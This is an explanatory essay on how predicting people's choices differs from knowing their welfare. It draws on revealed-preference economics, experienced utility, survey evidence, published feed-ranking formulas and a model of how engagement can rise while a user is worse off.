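# Predicting what a person will choose versus knowing what is good for them

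## Forecasting a choice and judging a person's good

Predicting a person's behavior means estimating how likely they are to do something in a given situation. Knowing what is good for them means knowing which of their options would leave them better off. Shopkeepers, doctors and parents do some of both, and in daily life the two mostly agree because people tend to choose things that suit them. The difference has become more visible with recommendation systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees. These systems learn from records of past behavior, but the companies that run them often describe the results as what users like, value or find relevant. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how far accurate prediction justifies such descriptions.

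### The smart pantry

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine an automated pantry that records what its owner eats and orders food to match. Much of it works well. She never runs out of milk, and she occasionally receives a sample of a food she had never heard of and turns out to like. But she eats Doritos whenever they are in front of her. She knows this, so she has settled on having a few small bags and no large ones. The pantry records how quickly she finishes the chips but not her decision to limit them, so it orders more of them in bigger bags, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

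Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the manufacturer wants only for her to enjoy the pantry in the long run, so that she buys another or tells her friends. The pantry's model also correctly predicts that she will finish a large bag of chips if there is one in the cupboard. A bad forecast would have been easier to catch, because the chips would have gone stale on the shelf.

What she will do, what she wants, and what is good for her are separate questions here. Whether the bag is empty each night is evidence about what she will do. What she wants is harder to determine, since at nine in the evening she wants the chips and also wants to be someone who leaves them alone. Kleinberg and colleagues define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. By that definition, she wants the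 small bags.

The small bags are probably good for her, but we can't tell from the story. If she is underweight and anxious, and the rule about bags is one of forty that restrict her life more every year, then even her calm, considered preference is bad for her, and a pantry stocked to satisfy it would harm her. Kleinberg and colleagues move from preferences to well-being within a single paragraph. That step is harmless for chips, but in general it needs an argument.

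### Terms

A *choice* is what a person does when she could have done something else. It can differ from what she wants. For example, a diner who wants the Gewürztraminer but is afraid of mispronouncing it may order the Merlot.

*Behavioral prediction* is an estimate of how probable an act is in a given situation, not advice about whether to do it. A bartender who starts pouring a regular's fourth beer as the customer walks back to the bar is predicting the order without recommending it. *Predictive accuracy* is how closely such estimates match what people do in cases the system has not seen. A waiter who can recite everything a customer ordered last year has a good memory, but testing whether he can predict requires comparing his guess about tonight's order with what the customer chooses.

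A *proxy* is a measured quantity used in place of one that matters but is hard to measure. Schools use attendance as a proxy for attention, though a pupil can attend class without paying attention. On social media the usual proxy is *engagement*, meaning recorded use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, the first author of a study of one "For You" feed, says platforms rely on engagement to gauge users' interest because it is easy to measure.

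*Satisfaction* is a person's own favorable judgment of something when asked about it. A man who spends forty minutes on an airline's website because he cannot find the cancel button is highly engaged but not at all satisfied. Someone may use a bus timetable app for only five seconds a day and still hate to lose it.

Satisfaction in turn differs from *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while the person lives through it. People usually judge how satisfied they are afterwards, when their memory of the experience has changed. A hiker who was cold and wet for six hours may sincerely tell friends that evening that the walk was wonderful.

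*Regret* is the person's later judgment that they should have chosen otherwise. A choice can turn out badly without the person regretting it. For example, a couple whose picnic is rained out after every forecast predicted sun may be miserable without thinking they chose wrongly.

*Welfare*, or a person's interests, is what is good for the person, whichever theory of the good is correct. It can differ from everything above at once. For example, a retired man chose his financial adviser freely, enjoys their lunches and gives her five stars, but she has been losing his savings without his knowledge. He doesn't regret choosing her, and he won't unless he finds out.

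Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, often adding that the desires must be informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. On any of these views, a pantry that correctly predicts what its owner will eat can still serve her badly. She may keep eating chips long after they stop giving her any pleasure, she wants to eat less than she does, and if health is on the list, the large bags are bad for her even if she comes to want them. The gap between predicting her choices and knowing what is good for her is probably narrowest on a desire theory, because a choice is often decent evidence of a desire, and economists have built formal criteria for when welfare can be inferred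 from choices.

### Notation

Let *X* stand for what is known about the person and the situation, *C* for the choice, *M* for the mental state behind the choice, and *W* for the person's welfare. (X without italics, used below, is the social network formerly called Twitter.) In the pantry example, *X* might consist of the time, nine on a Tuesday evening, the large bag in the cupboard, and a month of eating records. *C* is opening the bag, *M* is the craving together with the standing wish to eat less, and *W* is how well things go for her, as far as this evening's options affect that.

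A predictor trains on many past pairs of *X* and *C* and learns P(*C* | *X*), the probability of *C* given *X*. Suppose that for this Tuesday it gives 0.80 to the Doritos, 0.15 to an apple and 0.05 to eating nothing. A welfare judgment ranks the same options by *W*, with or without numbers, and might put the apple first and the Doritos last. The two orders differ, but both the forecast and the ranking can be correct. If she opens the bag on eight such evenings out of ten, the estimate of 0.80 is right, but that is no evidence against ranking the Doritos last.

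The training records contain neither *M* nor *W*. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing *M*. They call a task an *inversion problem* when its goal is an unmeasured mental state that someone must infer from behavior, and they argue that algorithms should try to infer that state, not just predict behavior. In one of their hypothetical examples, a survey finds that fifty-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while eighteen-year-old athletes have few qualms. An owner from each group could have the same P(*C* | *X*) on a given evening, but a good pantry would presumably stock their shelves differently.

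### From predictions to a ranked feed

A social media feed handles posts roughly as the pantry handles food, and companies have published a fair amount about the procedure. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page the company updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook orders short videos:

1. The system gathers the videos it could show.
2. A lightweight model cuts these to somewhere between 10 and 100.
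3. Further models make predictions about the user's response to each.
4. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts by it.

Meta lists ten of the system's significant predictions, and all of them are about what the user will do, such as how long she will watch a video and whether she will finish it, like it, hide it, ask to see less of its kind, or move on to another. None of the ten is a prediction of value, although Meta says that videos the system predicts will "provide more value for you" appear higher.

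Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, dated March 2025, describes much the same procedure as the Reels page but on a larger scale, with about 1,000 candidates and scores for the top 200. It describes the system as ordering videos by predicting which ones the user is "most likely to engage with", while the Reels page uses the phrase "most likely to be interested in". Although the wording differs, both pages list the same sort of predictions, such as whether the user will watch, like or hide a video.

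Meta's pages give no formula for the score. The social network X does give one, in the description of its "For You" feed that accompanied a code release of May 2026. A neural network takes the user's history of engagement and a candidate post, and puts out a probability for each of fifteen acts, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Then:

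Final Score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

The system scores a post by multiplying the probability of each action by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After some adjustments, the system sorts posts by score and keeps the top ones. In the notation above, each action is one possible *C*, and its probability is P(*C* | *X*), where *X* includes the post itself.

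The weights became public in August 2026, when the company released a much larger part of its code. It held back the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict rule violations, Kumari reported at the time in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, −43 for "not interested", −31 for a block, about −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

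*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the released code, explains that these weights multiply the estimated chance that this particular viewer will act. The formula doesn't count what other people have done, so it is wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as some people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so without a large weight their tiny probabilities would barely affect the sum.

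An example with made-up probabilities shows the arithmetic. It compares two posts, a photograph from a botanical garden the viewer follows and an insulting political remark by a stranger.

| Predicted act | Weight | Probability, photograph | Probability, insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.16** | **0.31** |

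The viewer is ten times as likely to like the photograph, but the insult ranks higher because she is eight times as likely to reply to it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, after the sum the code multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, which lowers the insult's score to about 0.23, still above the photograph's. The code also reduces the scores of repeat posts by one author, so the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent. If the estimated chance of the insult being reported were one in a thousand instead of one in two thousand, its score would fall to about 0.15 and the photograph would rank first.

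Changing a weight can have the same effect without changing any forecast. The code adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts between accounts that follow each other. If the photograph had come from a friend who follows the viewer back, with the same probabilities, it would have scored 0.31, more than the discounted insult.

So the ranking uses two kinds of number. The probabilities are forecasts, which the company can check against what users do. The weights are settings that someone chose, partly to compensate for how rare some acts are and partly, it seems, to favor the acts the company wants more of. No amount of data on who replied to what can show that a reply deserves ten times the weight of a like. Companies also revise the weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed this of an earlier release, in which the published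 file had already changed once.

Any view about the user's mind has to enter through the weights. X says the negative weights push down content "the user would likely dislike". This is a small, reasonable inference from *C* to *M*, since few people mute an author they enjoy. Replies are harder to interpret. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the study that Epstein worked on, told Stanford HAI that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry. The published formula has a single term for replies, so an angry reply and a grateful one add the same amount to a post's score if they are equally probable.

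## When a choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser

A company that counts a reply as a sign of value assumes that what people do shows what is good for them. Economists made much the same assumption about shopping for more than half a century, and they and their critics have worked out in some detail where it holds. They disagree about how choices relate to welfare. Some economists define a person's welfare by her choices. Others treat choices as evidence that can mislead, or accept only choices made under certain conditions. Some psychologists measure welfare without looking at choices.

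### Choice as the standard

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy, without claiming anything about the satisfaction they get from it. This approach became known as revealed preference. A shopper who takes pears when she could have had plums reveals a preference for pears. The main requirement is that her choices be consistent. If she once took pears when she could have had plums, she must not take plums on another day when she could have pears. If her choices from every small menu pass this test, an economist can summarize them in a single ranking and use it to predict what she will take from a larger menu.

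A ranking inferred from a person's choices is a tool for prediction. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two ways of using it to judge welfare. On one reading, choices reveal the person's true objectives, and economists should respect those. On the other, saying that pears are better for her than plums means only that she chooses pears over plums, and her choices guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Bernheim traces the second reading to the origins of revealed preference.

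Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend a strict form of the second reading. For them, a change improves someone's welfare, in the economist's sense, if she would choose it. Whether it would also make her happy is a question for psychologists, and evidence about her feelings or her brain cannot refute an economic model, because the model is only about choices. A critic writing for Econlib (2006) agrees that fields that study different things can't contradict each other, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, since some of its content could not be revealed by any general choice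 procedure.

The choice standard is politically attractive. Thoma (2020) credits the orthodox approach with humility about other people's interests, because the economist doesn't claim to know better than the shopper. The standard would also remove the gap between predicting what people choose and knowing what is good for them, because it defines the second by the first. If the pantry's owner reliably takes the large bag of chips over the small one, then by this standard the large bag is better for her, and her wish to eat less matters only if she acts on it.

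Choices are harder to use as evidence of what is good for the chooser when they conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug as a gift and then said how much they would sell it back for. Students in both groups ended up with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which valuation is wrong, and an economist who accepts only choices as evidence has no way to find out.

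Amartya Sen raised a different objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". People sometimes act from what he called commitment, choosing something they believe will leave them worse off than another option would. Suppose a nurse stays for a second shift because a colleague's child is ill. She knows she would be better off asleep, but she thinks she ought to stay. It would be odd to conclude from her choice that staying was better for her.

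Staying may have served the nurse's interests after all, if she would have felt guilty at home. But if someone insists that every such choice serves the chooser's interests, we learn nothing about nurses from his claim, because no behavior could count against it. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this problem by using "welfare" as a technical term for what she would choose. The hospital therefore can't learn from a finding about welfare in this sense whether its nurses are doing well.

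### Choice as fallible evidence

The nurse is an easier case for someone who thinks that choices are only evidence of welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends this view in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, having argued for it with Michael McPherson in 2009. Hausman thinks that people prefer one thing to another when they rank it higher after considering everything they think is relevant to its value. Infante and colleagues quote his conclusion that satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, "does not constitute well-being". Preferences are still evidence of well-being because people usually have reasonable beliefs about what will be good for them, and those beliefs shape what they prefer.

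We can therefore infer what is good for a person from her choice only if three conditions hold. She must be choosing for her own sake, which the nurse was not. She must have true beliefs about her options, unlike a man who buys a used car without knowing that its brakes are failing. And she must judge well. Hausman lists inertia, inattention, overconfidence, shortsightedness, conformity and addiction among the flaws that spoil judgment. Suppose a man has paid for an unused gym membership for six years because he has to cancel it by letter. Even if each monthly payment counts as a choice, those choices are almost no evidence of the gym's value to him.

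How strongly a choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser depends on how she made it, not on how predictable it is. Suppose a woman is choosing between soup and another dish, and each is equally likely to be the better one for her. If she picks the better dish nine times in ten, seeing her take the soup raises the probability that the soup is better from 0.5 to 0.9. Now suppose she always takes the nearer dish, and the staff put the dishes out at random. Anyone who could see the counter could predict her choice perfectly, but seeing her take the soup would leave the probability at 0.5.

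An analyst can't tell from a choice alone whether these conditions hold. The sale of the car looks the same whether or not the buyer knew about the brakes. Hausman advises analysts to rely on preferences where the conditions hold, and elsewhere to reduce the influence of the flaws as far as they can, which he calls *purifying* preferences. In practice, this means estimating what someone would have preferred without the mistake, which requires a view of what counts as a mistake.

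### Counting some choices and not others

Bernheim and Rangel want to keep choice as the standard while handling conflicts like the one over the mugs. Under their cautious rule, option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if, in every situation that counts, she never chooses *y* when both are available.

They build the rule from two parts. A choice situation consists of a menu, *A*, and an *ancillary condition*, *d*, which is some feature of the moment of choosing that may affect what she does but that isn't part of what she gets. Examples are the order of the list and which option is the default. The situations that count make up the *welfare-relevant domain*, *G*. In symbols,

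*x* P\* *y* if, for every (*A*, *d*) in *G* with both *x* and *y* in *A*, she does not choose *y*.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the features of an option from the conditions under which it is chosen by asking what would change if a planner chose for the buyer. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so color is a feature of the car. The buyer's mood would no longer affect the choice, so it is a condition of choosing.

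Suppose a shopper buys chips when she is hungry and fruit when she is not. Her hunger when she eats affects how she experiences the food, so Bernheim and Rangel would count it as part of the option. To isolate hunger at the moment of choosing, suppose instead that she orders for delivery at four the following Thursday, sometimes when she is hungry and sometimes just after lunch. The shop also sells rice cakes, which she takes only when there is nothing else.

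| Menu for next Thursday | Ordering hungry | Ordering after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, fruit | Chips | Fruit |
| Chips, rice cakes | Chips | Chips |
| Fruit, rice cakes | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Chips | Fruit |

If we count her choices in every row and column, chips and fruit are both better for her than rice cakes, because she never takes rice cakes when chips or fruit is available. The rule does not rank chips against fruit, since she takes each at least once when the other is available.

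If someone discards the orders she placed while hungry, only the last column, her after-lunch orders, remains. She never takes chips there when fruit is available, so fruit counts as better for her. Discarding the after-lunch orders instead makes chips count as better, by the same rule and from the same records, so the result depends on which orders one keeps.

In an experiment described by Infante and colleagues, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered workers free snacks, including apples and Mars bars, to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

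Even without discarding anything, the rule has two useful properties. First, it can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it put chips above fruit, fruit above rice cakes, and rice cakes above chips. If she were offered all three, she couldn't take any of them, because the option ranked above it would also be on the menu. But she has to take something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. This argument requires the menu of three to be among the situations that count. Second, when she picks something in a situation that counts, the rule never ranks anything else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this second property settles fewer comparisons than theirs.

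The drawback of this rule is that it often leaves open what is best for a person. In one example, a man picks strawberry jam when there is one other flavor, whatever it is, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule allows that strawberry is best for him and also that taking nothing is. When a person's choices conflict widely enough, the rule may settle hardly anything.

Bernheim and Rangel allow us to disregard a choice when judging the chooser's welfare if there is evidence that she misunderstood her options, because she overlooked some of them, forgot a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees an empty road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His stepping out doesn't show that he wanted to be hit. They make a similar argument about addiction. They argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's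 system for forecasting reward, so that it malfunctions around familiar cues, and that choices made around those cues shouldn't be used to judge the person's welfare.

Hunger is less clearly a reason of this kind. If the shopper orders while hungry, she may overestimate how much she will want chips on Thursday. But the delivery comes at four in the afternoon, when she may well be hungry again, so the order she placed after lunch could be the one based on a bad forecast. Finding out would take evidence about what she expected each time she ordered and how much she wanted the chips on Thursday.

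Bernheim and Rangel don't think she could settle it herself by saying which of her two orders should stand. Her answer would be another choice, made either hungry or not, and someone could then ask which of her choices about choices should count, and so on without end. They accept that the analyst has to decide. They suggest marking doubtful situations as provisionally suspect, checking how much the verdict depends on leaving them out, and settling serious disputes with evidence about how the person processed the information. For young children and people with dementia, nearly every situation may be suspect, and Bernheim and Rangel concede that someone else must then judge what is good for them.

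This answer is fair but incomplete. An analyst who wants to call fruit better has to state which of the shopper's choices she is ignoring, and others can then dispute that. But a grocer who wants to sell more chips and a doctor who wants the shopper to eat fewer could both use the procedure honestly while starting from different suspicions, and often there won't be evidence to decide between them.

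### The agent behind the errors

Infante and colleagues think the problem is more basic than missing evidence. They argue that much of the work on correcting people's choices assumes that inside each person is a perfectly rational one, whose consistent preferences would show in the person's choices if not for lapses of attention, memory and self-control. They call this the *inner rational agent*. No economist believes in it literally, but the corrections make sense only if something like it exists.

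They test the idea on a man called Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. The position of the cake could still affect what SuperReasoner chooses. He may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake and still find that his reasons don't determine which is better overall. If he then feels drawn to whichever is in front, as Joe does, he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. So Joe's switching needn't be an error, and there may be no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

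Hausman replied that Joe's case isn't so mysterious. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and saying so requires no inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe's regrets depend on the setting. In front of the mirror, not hungry and looking at his waistline, he regrets eating the cake. If he had found in the cafeteria that he'd brought too little money for it, he might have regretted that too. Treating the man at the mirror as the real Joe favours one setting over the other, and that preference is what needed a justification. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self may not settle the question, because his answer may depend on the setting he is in when asked.

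A later reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, roughly the quality of someone's reasoning, from structural rationality, roughly whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purified preferences need only structural rationality. This keeps the corrections without the imaginary reasoner, but it may not help with Joe, whose attitudes could be made to fit together with either cake or fruit ranked first.

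The critique has its limits. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that overpays for the same gas has made a mistake, because everyone can agree in advance that paying less is better. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel attribute the London pedestrian's error to how he perceived the road, not to how he weighed his options, so correcting it assumes little about any hidden preferences. The critique is most damaging when a person understands her options perfectly well and the dispute is about how much weight each consideration should get. This is true of the choice between cake and fruit, and of many of the choices that people most want to correct.

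### Welfare measured apart from choice

If choices can't settle such cases, perhaps feelings can. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished *decision utility*, the weight that an outcome carries in someone's choice, from experienced utility, which they added up moment by moment. If *u*(*t*) is how she feels at time *t*, the experienced utility of an episode is the integral

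∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*,

which amounts to a running total. Suppose the shopper rates each minute from −5 to 5. After the chips she gives ten minutes a 3 and the next fifty a −1, for a total of −20. After the fruit she gives ten minutes a 1 and the rest a 0, for a total of 10. She may still choose chips every time. Decision utility then puts chips first and experienced utility puts fruit first, and on Kahneman's approach her choice was a mistake.

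Someone could then check the claim without relying on what she chose, which is the measure's great advantage. But choosing the measure involves a view of what welfare is. A hedonist would treat the total as welfare itself, or close to it, while a desire theorist would treat it as one more proxy, since the shopper may care about things other than how her afternoon feels. Bernheim grants that equating welfare with well-being is intuitively appealing, but argues that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

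Reports of happiness also pose a practical problem because, like choices, they depend on context. Infante and colleagues cite research in which people judging their lives as a whole gave extra weight to whatever was on their minds. Minute-by-minute ratings should suffer less from this, because people judge only the present, but someone still has to decide how to weigh dull minutes against good ones. Kahneman himself later gave up on happiness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

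### Choice and expected happiness compared

To estimate how often the two standards disagree, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. The survey used thirteen hypothetical scenarios, each with two options. In one, a job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 and leaves time for six. Most respondents said both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. The others answered only one question, so that the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

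On average the two answers matched 83 percent of the time. The average hides a wide range, from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending on the scenario and the questionnaire. These are some of the results from people who answered both questions, in percent:

| Choice | Respondents | Same option for both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
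|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Sleep or income | National sample | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| Sleep or income | Students | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Concert or duty | Denver patients | 81 | 7 | 12 |
| Interesting work or practical career | Students | 62 | 35 | 3 |

(The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness, and rounding keeps one row from adding up to 100.)

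In the choice between sleep and income, almost all the mismatches were in one direction, with people expecting to be happier with more sleep but saying they would take the money. Carelessness alone should produce about as many mismatches in each direction, as happened with the apple and the orange. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, including time, friends and a visit home, people favored money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness.

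In the concert row, 7 percent expected to be happier at the concert but would do their duty, which is consistent with Sen's objection about commitment. But 12 percent would go to the concert even though they expected the dutiful option to make them happier. A moral pull away from happiness can't explain those answers, though temptation might.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Within scenarios, expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, the eleven other aspects together explained 21 percent, and all twelve explained 41 percent. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status each added some predictive power. In scenarios modeled on students' important decisions, such as which college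 to attend or which career to follow, happiness explained less and the other aspects explained more.

These results are limited because the choices were hypothetical and the happiness was predicted. People who are wrong about what makes them happy could still choose exactly what they expect to make them happier. Asking the same people both questions also seemed to widen the gap a little. The average difference between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and 7.4 when different people did. The near-perfect agreement over fruit doesn't carry over to tempting foods, such as chips at nine in the evening, because few people struggle to resist fruit.

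The last row of the table has a different interpretation under each of the four accounts. For Gul and Pesendorfer, the practical career is better for the 35 percent who would choose it, whatever they expect to feel. Hausman would want to know whether they were choosing for themselves or to please their parents. Bernheim and Rangel would ask whether the same students would choose differently in other circumstances. Anyone who equates welfare with experienced happiness would suspect that the students were making a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues take no position on which answer best shows a person's preferences. When they asked students about any mismatches between their choices and their expected happiness, only 7 percent called them mistakes, but 23 percent thought they would regret them.

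## How engagement can rise while the user is worse off

The students who expected to regret their answers had thought about them, but on a video app the next clip often starts before the user has decided to watch it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of what happens when a company infers what people want from such behavior. They begin with a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling it may repeat the smart pantry's mistake, but refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

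### A user with two systems

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her, while System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. Psychologists use these names in a richer sense, but here they are little more than labels.

Consider a woman who opens a video app after dinner. When a video appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. When it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays or leaves. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app in the first place. Four numbers describe her situation:

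- *v* is the average value of a video to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants videos.
- *W* is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one video takes, such as reading. It is not the welfare *W* of the opening section.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video appeals to system 1, so that she takes the next one unasked. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

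Once system 2 has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, but each still costs her *W*.

Her session therefore has a wanted part and an overrun. In the wanted part she watches one video for certain, another with probability *q*, another with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). She gains *v* from each video and gives up *W* to watch it, so the wanted part is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*). System 1 may be active during this part, but that makes no difference, because both systems would lead her to watch the next video.

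The overrun starts when system 2 has had enough. If the last wanted video didn't appeal to system 1, she leaves at once. Otherwise she watches another, and she keeps going until a video fails to appeal. The expected number of extra videos is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*), and each costs her *W*. Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

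expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the utility comes out negative, system 2 keeps her off the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. She wants ten videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the videos become more compulsive and nothing else changes.

| *p* | Expected overrun | Expected session length | Expected utility |
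|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Just above 10/11 | None, because she stays away | 0 | 0 |

### What the company sees

The company in the model observes session length, its measure of engagement, but not the user's utility. Suppose it raises *p* in small steps, comparing each new mix of videos with the previous one. Sessions grow from 10 videos to 11, then 14, then 20, so every step looks like an improvement to the company. At the next step the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

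Her utility reaches zero exactly where sessions are longest because she keeps visiting as long as a visit is worth anything to her, and a slightly higher *p* makes her sessions slightly longer. So whenever she still benefits, raising *p* a little would increase engagement. Engagement peaks when she loses as much from the overrun as she gained from the wanted videos.

A company can also lengthen sessions by offering better videos. In one of the paper's examples, *p* stays at zero while *v* and *q* rise together. If each rises by 0.05 from the values above, her expected session grows from 10 videos to 20 and her utility from 10 to 21. The company would record the same average session with the most compulsive videos, but her utility would be 0. It could forecast session length perfectly in both cases.

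More detailed records of session length don't solve the problem. Take *v* = 3 and compare two users. The first wants ten videos on average and overruns by four (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8). The second wants five and overruns by nine (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9). Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the probability of any session length, so a company with millions of sessions from each user would see the same distribution of lengths for both, even though a visit is worth 16 to the first user and 1 to the second.

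### When longer sessions are good news

Compulsive videos may also be more enjoyable, even to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this in an example where *v* rises with *p*. Suppose that *v* is 2 + 0.4*p*, with *q* and *W* as before. At *p* = 0.5 the ten wanted videos bring her a net 12 and the overrun subtracts 1, so her utility is 11. This is the most she can get, and more than the 10 she had with no compulsion. At *p* = 0.8 her utility has fallen to 9.2. A company that maximized session length would raise *p* to about 0.93, where she watches nearly 24 videos and gains nothing.

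Content can waste a user's time even when she has no impulsive side. Suppose she wants to fix a dripping tap. A short, clear video is worth 6 to her, and she needs two on average, so with *W* = 1 her utility is 10. A long series that covers the same repair is worth 1.5 per episode and takes ten episodes, so her utility is 5. The company would choose the series because it keeps her five times as long. Session length doesn't depend on *v*, the value of the videos, which affects only whether she comes.

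Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it has a higher *p*, or a higher *q* and a lower *v*.

They also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing utility when no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value. For instance, suppose that *p*, which measures compulsiveness, never exceeds 0.05, that the value *v* always lies within 0.05 of 2, and that the best content would keep the user for ten videos. Their bound then implies that maximizing session length lowers her utility by at most about 1.1, from a maximum of about 10. But session lengths alone don't show whether a company's content meets these conditions.

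### A company that means well

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company in this model wants only to make users better off. It maximizes engagement because it believes that people who stay longer are getting more out of staying, which is the revealed-preference assumption applied to a feed. They point out that an altruistic outsider who wrote a free browser plugin to re-rank a user's feed according to her past activity would make the same mistake, because the outsider would also have only her behavior to go on. Replacing the managers or banning advertising wouldn't help unless the company also learned something about *p*, *q* and *v*.

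Under the model, the company could learn this in several ways. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. If the average answer is ten videos and the average session is fourteen, the average overrun is four, so *p* is 0.8. It could insert breaks into the feed and see who leaves, since a break gives system 2 a chance to take over and users who still want videos will continue. It could also track how many people open the app as well as how long they stay, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the content is junk food.

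Surveys yield far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to check whether engagement can be trusted for a given kind of content, not to replace it. Someone also has to assume what a break or a survey answer means, because the behavioral data don't show this. Minimizing the overrun is a poor goal, because the user whose utility was highest at *p* = 0.5 overran by one video each evening, and a user who never opens the app has no overrun at all.

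The same error can affect the design of a page. Suppose a site lets the user pick the next video from a row of suggestions. A longer row is more likely to include something system 2 would value, but also more likely to include something system 1 can't resist. If each suggestion independently has a 20 percent chance of being irresistible to system 1, a row of five has a 67 percent chance of including at least one such video, and a row of ten has an 89 percent chance. Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed such a case and found that the number of suggestions that maximized engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user, although they also found an example of the reverse.

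### How much depends on the assumptions

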